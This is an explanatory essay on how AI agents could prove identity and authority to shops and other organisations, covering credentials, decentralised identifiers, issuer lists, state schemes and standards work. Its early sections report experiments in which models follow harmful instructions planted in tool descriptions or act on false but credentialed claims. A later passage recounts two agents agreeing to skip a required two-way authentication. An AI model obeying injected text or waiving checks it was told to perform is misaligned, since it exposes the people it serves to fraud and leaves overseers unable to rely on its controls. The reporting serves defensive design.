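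In *Same Payload, Different Channel*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) gave ten models the same harmful instructions, word for word, in either a user's message or text connected with a tool. When the same tools were available in both cases, most models followed the instructions more often when they came in the user's message. On average, the success rate for tool text was 11.6 percentage points lower in models trained specifically for agent work and 35.8 points lower in general-purpose models. Only GPT-OSS 120B clearly showed the opposite pattern.

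The models trained for agent work followed 53.3 per cent of the instructions in tool descriptions, but only 6.7 per cent of those in tool results. A model may therefore treat another agent's reply mostly as information, rather than as instructions, if the reply arrives as a tool result. But Syed and Yasaei didn't present any of the text as coming from another agent, so this is only indirect evidence.

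Models also respond to labels when they receive advice instead of orders. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, asked four models yes-or-no questions and told them how others had answered. On reading-comprehension questions, when nine "experts" gave the wrong answer, the models gave it too 36.5 per cent of the time. When the nine were other language models, the figure was 16 per cent, not far above the 10 to 12 per cent that the models got wrong without advice. Nine "friends" had about as much influence as nine language models. The advisers were imaginary, so the differences between the groups came entirely from their labels, which any sender could write.

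Results from other tests are less consistent. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms, but tended to choose the algorithm to make a prediction even when the experts had a better record. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) reports that models rely too much on their peers' opinions, even when those opinions contradict what the models know, and make little use of the peers' past accuracy. These experiments suggest that a model's trust depends heavily on labels, roles and where the text appears, none of which shows whether a statement is true. They don't support a general rule that models obey agents more than people.

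### What a credential does to a model's judgement

A credential can make a model more willing to act without making it better at spotting false claims. Zhu and colleagues gave models claims such as "the expense is approved" and let them choose whether to pay. Each task had two versions with the same text, but the claim was true in one and false in the other.

Claude Sonnet 5 and Nemotron 3 Super acted on false claims 33 to 42 percentage points more often when the claims came with authenticated authority than when they were unsigned. They also acted on true claims more often, by about the same amount. As with local validation, no model could have told the true claims from the false ones, because everything it could see was identical in both cases.

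In another test by Zhu and colleagues, a verified identity that carried no authority had no consistent effect on whether models acted on false claims. Claude never acted on them and Llama 4 Maverick almost always did, whether or not the sender's identity was verified. Nemotron acted on half of the false claims when they were unsigned and on none when the identity was verified. But it acted on 83.3 per cent of the false claims when the message included irrelevant data, so its response may have had little to do with identity.

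Zhu and colleagues also gave the models invalid proofs of authority. Nemotron and Llama still tried to act in 52.1 and 54.2 per cent of cases, compared with 0.8 per cent for GPT-5.4 and none for Claude. None of the attempts succeeded, because ordinary software checked the proof before carrying out the action. This check didn't depend on the model noticing an invalid proof, but it would have let through a false claim that came with a valid one.

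Distrusting every other agent also has a drawback. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) describes a tradeoff in which agents with more trust in each other complete more tasks, but also reveal more than they should and drift beyond what they are allowed to do. Ghosh suggests checking each message in software before the model sees it, discarding those that fail, and labeling every remaining claim as either proven or the sender's word. For the refund, the payments agent's software would confirm Alice's approval and the $200 limit. The model would see "the parcel never arrived" labeled as agent-5512's word, and the shop would look up the delivery before paying.

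## Who could vouch for agents across organisations?

The shop could check the refund token because it had already paired `https://assistant.example` with the right key. Suppose the next request comes from an agent whose token was issued by `https://helper.example`, a company the shop has never heard of. The token names the payments agent as its audience and expires in three minutes, and the requesting agent proves that it holds the matching key. The shop still has no reason to rely on what Helper states about its customers, and it can't get one from the token.

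### Why this is easier inside one firm

When the shop's catalogue agent writes to its payments agent, the same administrator has issued both agents' credentials, told each agent which key to accept, and can withdraw either credential. The administrator chose the name "catalogue-agent" and so knows what it refers to. If a refund goes wrong, the shop bears the loss whichever agent was at fault, so nobody needs evidence that would convince an outsider.

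*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for Australia's industry department, sorts deployments by how much governance the agents' owners share. One organisation may govern every agent, or several may deploy agents under agreed rules, as in a marketplace whose operator enrols members and expels those who cheat. In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure without any central authority. As shared governance decreases, more of the controls are beyond the reach of the firm deploying the agent. The framework lists agent identity standards among the missing pieces that those controls depend on.

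The shop and Helper meet in the open environment, where the number of decisions is itself a problem. With 50 assistant companies and 10,000 shops, there are 500,000 pairs, and in each pair the shop has to find out who the company is, obtain its key and keep up with changes. If they all used one issuer, the 50 companies would each enrol with it and the 10,000 shops would each decide whether to rely on it, for a total of 10,050 decisions.

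The web had a similar problem because browsers connect to websites their users have never visited. Certificate authorities solved much of it, and Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority, now issues certificates automatically and for free. Helper can get one today, but so can the owner of the look-alike `payments-shop.example`, because Let's Encrypt checks only who controls the domain.

A computer can check from outside whether someone controls a domain, but not whether Helper's customers really asked for their refunds, or whether Helper will pay for the ones they didn't ask for. Browser makers also supply a list of accepted authorities, so people who buy shoes online don't have to choose one themselves. Shops have no comparable, widely shared list of issuers of agent credentials.

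### Extending OAuth and workload identity

Many companies already issue credentials to their own programs, or "workloads". SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) gives each program a name such as `spiffe://assistant.example/refunds/5512`. When a program requests a credential, a service on the same machine checks details such as which software image the program came from and which account runs it. If these match an entry that an administrator made earlier, the program gets a short-lived certificate or signed token in that name. This avoids having to install a password beforehand that could leak.

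Two companies can connect their systems by exchanging public keys. The shop's software can then verify any name that begins with `spiffe://assistant.example`, and OAuth controls what each program may do. A newer proposal, the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, lets a company's login service sign a statement about an employee, which another company's authorisation server exchanges for an access token. The second company must already trust the first one's login service.

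The best argument for this approach is that engineers know the parts and can use them now. In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) apply OAuth and the work of the WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) standards group to agents instead of defining new protocols. They work for Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta. Several of these companies sell identity products and would benefit if customers also used those products to manage agents.

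But companies exchange keys only after they have agreed to deal with each other. The shop has a reason to do this with the assistant company but not with Helper. Even after an exchange, the name in a credential means whatever the other company's administrator decided. Hushmesh, a company with a rival design, argued in a comment under the NIST post by Fisher and Galluzzo that a receiver also has to trust the other company's operators, key management and infrastructure, and that the number of things to trust grows as agents call other agents.

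Fisher and Galluzzo consider consumers' agents the harder case, because a shop has little or no control over the agent's identity and may not be able to tell the agent apart from the customer.

### Decentralised identifiers and third-party credentials

An issuer usually both names an agent and vouches for it. Decentralised identifiers (DIDs) separate these two jobs. The agent, or whoever runs it, creates a key pair and an identifier, and publishes the current public key in a DID document. Some designs keep these documents on a distributed ledger, a database that several organisations maintain so that none can rewrite it unnoticed. Other parties then sign credentials about the identifier. The agent stores the credentials, shows a receiver the relevant ones and proves that it holds the matching private key.

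This would suit Helper quite well. It could collect credentials from its bank, an auditor and an insurer, and its agents could show them to a shop that had never dealt with Helper. The shop could check the signatures without contacting any of the three, and Helper's agents could replace their keys without asking anyone's permission.

The identifier by itself shows only that the same key holder has come back, and a swindler can create a thousand identifiers for almost nothing. Everything else depends on whether the shop accepts the bank, auditor or insurer that vouches for the agent. In *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials*, Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues (2025) describe a working prototype but leave open how to identify trustworthy issuers and what law would back them.

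Their prototype had two security domains, standing in for two organisations, with two agents in each. It worked as follows.

1. When a new agent starts, its domain's orchestrator gives it a basic credential, which says little more than that it is an agent.
2. The agent shows this credential to an issuing agent in the same domain, and the two authenticate each other.
3. The issuing agent gives it a richer credential, which can state its role and permissions.
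4. Agents from different domains exchange their richer credentials over A2A.

The basic credential is useless in the other domain because the orchestrator's key is available only in its home domain. The richer credential works there because the issuing agent's key is on a public test ledger, operated by the Province of British Columbia, where a receiver can find the right key for an identifier. This also depends on the researchers' assumption that each domain trusts the other's issuer, which is harder to establish than the right key.

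### When the language model runs the procedure

Ordinary software in the prototype did the signing and verifying. OpenAI's language models, instructed in plain language, chose the next step and passed credentials between the software and the other agent. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues ran the procedure inside each domain 100 times per model, and the exchange between domains ten times per model.

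GPT-4.1 completed nearly every run of the exchange between domains and of the procedure inside one domain. It often failed inside the other domain, although the instructions were largely the same. Models requested data they already had, waited indefinitely for a message that wasn't coming, or acted as if they were at different steps of the procedure. Sometimes a model left out or misspelled a required field when copying a credential. The signature check then correctly failed, so an honest agent could not authenticate.

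In a more serious failure, one agent failed to authenticate itself, and both agents agreed that one-way authentication was enough to issue a credential, although their instructions required it in both directions. The cryptography couldn't prevent this because the agents had agreed to skip the check. It happened once in more than 800 runs, but nobody in the experiment was trying to cause it, and an attacker could keep trying.

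Looking up identifiers and running the cryptographic tools took less than 1 per cent of the time, and the models took most of the rest. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues caution that the results depend heavily on their implementation. They plan to have ordinary software pass the credentials around. The model would still decide when to start an exchange, choose which credentials to share and interpret the claims.

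That last job may need more caution than they give it. Their design allows claims in free text, images or sound, so that organisations don't have to agree on a vocabulary first. But whoever writes a claim chooses its wording, and labels and wording easily sway models, so a shop would be unwise to base a payment decision on such a claim.

### Published lists of recognised issuers

If the shop can't judge Helper, it could rely on somebody who has. Jeyakumar, Chadwick and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Credentials for Recognition v0.9*, describe a format for publishing such judgements. The list is itself a signed credential. In simplified form, one from a retailers' association might look like this:

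```
issuer:         retailers-association.example
valid:          1 January 2026 to 1 January 2027
entry:          helper.example
recognised to:  issue
credential:     customer-agent credential
```

The shop decides once whether to rely on the association, instead of deciding separately about all 50 assistant companies. Helper's agent can send the list with its own credential, so the shop doesn't have to contact the association and reveal whose customers it is serving. Anyone may publish a list, including a government, an industry group or a single person, so there can be competing lists. A list can also refer to older ones, such as the European Union's lists of trust services.

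Anyone may publish a list, so Helper could publish one that recommends Helper. The signature would be valid, but as with the look-alike Agent Card, the shop still couldn't tell whether to trust Helper. Jeyakumar and colleagues warn that one bad list, passed from one party to the next, could quickly lead many of them to accept fraudulent issuers. They tell receivers to have an established reason to trust whoever issued the list, and not to treat another receiver's acceptance as evidence.

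Lists can also go out of date. The example lists in the specification are valid for five years, so a company that the publisher removes in the second year could keep attaching the earlier version. A receiver may ignore an attached list and fetch a newer one, but then it loses some of the privacy and convenience of using the attached one. The examples also name `learning-commission.example` as the issuer, although the signing key belongs to `accreditor.example`. This is probably a mistake, but a receiver that required the two to match would reject the list.

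A W3C community group published the specification in March 2026. It isn't a W3C standard, and the group describes it as experimental and unfit for production. People from Digital Bazaar and Spherity, which sell digital credential software, helped write it.

### State schemes

Governments already keep registers of people and companies. Estonia plans to assign digital identities to AI agents, and China has announced a "closed-loop system" with unified identity management for all agents, according to Biometric Update's *'Age of agentics' prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability*. The Chinese plan is part of a national standard for connecting agents, which has seven sub-standards. Both schemes are still plans, and these accounts of them are short and second-hand, so it is too early to judge how either would work.

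Most obviously, the state could link an agent's credential to a registered person or company. Estonia's identity cards already contain keys that residents use to sign documents. An Estonian customer could sign the first link of the delegation chain for a $120 refund, instead of having the assistant company sign it. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues suggest adapting eIDAS, the European Union's regulation on electronic identification, which already provides for choosing, monitoring and listing trusted issuers.

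The strongest argument for a state scheme is that it would have legal force. *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* (Biometric Update, 2026) points out that a standard can define how an agent authenticates itself, but can't establish who has to comply, who inspects them or what the penalty is. A government can do all three, and can also make a company pay when one of its agents claims a refund that nobody wanted.

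Agents can send messages across borders, but a government's powers mostly stop at its own. A shop in Canada has no particular reason to accept a credential from a Chinese register, and people's digital credentials still work poorly from one country to another. To avoid the same problem with agents, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, launched a focus group on identity for humans and agents in July 2026, backed by 54 governments. The group's specifications go to a study group whose work items on agents rose from eight to 25 in a year. But the ITU writes standards, so it too would depend on governments to enforce them.

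### Adapt existing standards or build new ones?

In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) what organisations use agents for, which risks worry them and what support they see for new protocols such as MCP. NIST wanted the answers to shape a demonstration project. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026) covers a talk by Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme. It reports that NIST received around 650 emailed responses, most with dozens of pages of attachments. Respondents disagreed about whether to adapt existing standards or start afresh, and Galluzzo said that more of them favoured adapting.

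He gave no figures for the split in that account. The project's framing may also have influenced the responses. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on AI Agent Identity Standards* (2026) describes the proposed project as applying existing identity standards to agents, so people who thought those standards were the wrong place to start had less reason to write in.

The argument for adapting existing standards is that the failures are familiar. Fisher and Galluzzo list shared passwords, long-lived tokens and overly broad access, all of which were problems in computer security long before agents. Existing standards already provide short-lived tokens that work for only one receiver and only with the right key. A new system would take years to become as mature, and careless developers could misuse it just as easily.

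Critics reply that agents change course during a job. Another commenter under the same post observed that an agent can switch tools, delegate or find another route to its goal, so the work can drift from what the customer wanted even when every identity is known and every permission is valid. Hushmesh goes further and calls for a new foundation in which cryptographic links connect agents to people, organisations and permissions, so that receivers can verify those connections themselves. It has spent several years developing such a system and presumably has an interest in its adoption.

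Some respondents wanted both. In *Re*, a submission to the consultation, astral100 (2026) called NIST's focus on OAuth and SPIFFE well founded for enterprises, but asked NIST to add decentralised identifiers for open networks. That division seems right. Companies with contracts can do a lot with the tools they have. On open networks, a new kind of identifier might let Helper show more credentials to more shops, but an auditor would still have to be willing to examine Helper, and the shops would still have to believe the auditor.

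NIST published ten design principles on 27 October in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026), every agent would be accountable under its own identity, separate from the people it works for but traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. People should step in when more is at stake, and a record the agent cannot alter should show what it did. NIST concedes that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle. It plans demonstrations and a practice guide, which could help a shop build such a system but would not oblige Helper to join one.

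### What the November IETF meeting took up

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) will probably write many of the technical rules. Anyone can submit an individual draft, and working groups adopt some of these as their own work. Adopted drafts can still change or fail. Discussion in a working group doesn't mean acceptance either, as Flanagan (2026) points out about the OAuth group's autumn meetings in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*.

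The OAuth and WIMSE groups held a joint session at the IETF's November 2026 meeting in San Francisco. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that they discussed, among other things, whether an OAuth client identifier names a piece of software or one running copy of it. The shop likewise can't tell which of the two "agent-5512" names.

Another session considered whether to start new work on auditing agents. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, argued that when agents act for users across several services, it is hard to establish afterwards who did what. The IETF had declined an earlier request for a session in July. Its November agenda listed the session as exploratory, not as a working group meeting. The agenda ruled out presentations of proposed solutions and allotted half an hour for open discussion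 of the scope and a draft charter. The underlying architecture, *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026), is an individual draft.

The two main proposals for applying WIMSE to agents are both drafts. One is by Kasselman and colleagues. API Evangelist noted that no working group had adopted its March version, and considered it safer to rely on the existing standards the draft combines than on the draft itself. The other, *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (2026), by Ni and Liu of Huawei, discusses how to give agents independent identities.

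| Work | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| WIMSE mutual TLS draft | certificates for programs that connect to each other | adopted, still under revision in July 2026 |
| Kasselman and colleagues | OAuth and WIMSE for agents | individual draft, July 2026 |
| Ni and Liu | WIMSE for agents | individual draft, expired September 2026 |
| Kuehlewind and Birkholz | records of what agents did and for whom | individual draft, September 2026 |
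| AUDIT | whether to form a group on such records | exploratory session, November 2026 |

The adopted work is for programs in general and deals with fairly small questions. For instance, the IETF notes show that the WIMSE group discussed at the July meeting whether a program's certificate should contain a domain name. Organisers of a possible new group on agent protocols also met in July, and their IETF slides left identity to WIMSE and authorisation to OAuth. IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) records a non-binding show of hands on that proposal.

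### The case against identifying every agent

Flanagan worries about what people would reveal if these efforts succeeded and every agent had a credential that shops, clinics and employers all recognised. A person reveals little by visiting several airline websites, but much more if their agent looks for a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. If the agent uses one identifier everywhere, the companies it deals with, or a data broker that buys their records, can combine these details.

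A long-lived identifier on a public ledger could make this easier, even though the DID document contains no personal details. The customer's agent could use a different identifier at each shop, but then a shop it cheated couldn't warn the others using an identifier they would recognise.

Identification also gives power to whoever decides which credentials count. A dominant marketplace could refuse a rival's agents or charge them for admission, and a government could cut off a critic's agents. Flanagan notes that agents that compare prices and buy without seeing advertisements threaten some business models. A shop that can recognise such agents can turn them away or show them higher prices.

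Small operators would have the most trouble. Helper might have three employees and no money for audits, insurance and the fees of several lists. Somebody who runs an open-source agent at home may have no company behind it. Once a few large issuers cover most customers, a shop gains little by accepting one more, so a rule meant to prevent fraud could also exclude competitors.

Supporters of identification reply that someone must be accountable for mistakes. Two industry coalitions told NIST that organisations must be able to reconstruct events and assign responsibility when an agent fails, according to Kotz in *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*. SpruceID, which sells digital credentials and wallets, also wants cryptography to trace every action to a responsible party. Proof, another supporter with a commercial interest, launched x401, an open protocol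 for asking who authorised an agent, together with the first live service that can provide that information, as Biometric Update reported.

Their argument is sound, but it requires only that somebody can trace the action, and that needn't be the shop. The assistant company could give its agent a different identifier at each shop and keep a private record of the customer behind it. The shop would see the issuer and the permission, and could ask the issuer, or a court, for the name if the refund turned out to be fraudulent. But the assistant company would know everything its customers' agents do, and so would a thief who copied its records. For some requests, such as one backed by a refund permit, nobody needs the customer's name.

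A lack of credentials can also shut people out. In June 2026 a US government directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update. A credential that proved only nationality might have let many of those users keep their access. But it would also have made the rest easier to exclude, and someone would first have had to collect everyone's nationality.

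Competing lists of issuers best address the worry about gatekeepers, provided that shops accept more than one list. For small operators, a free, automatic issuer modelled on Let's Encrypt could certify narrow facts, such as that whoever controls `helper.example` also controls a certain agent's key. That would be enough for questions about delivery dates. For refunds, Helper could leave a deposit with the shop or with a third party both trust. A deposit of $1,000 would cover eight mistaken refunds of $120, and the shop could accept Helper's requests up to that total without knowing much else about the company.
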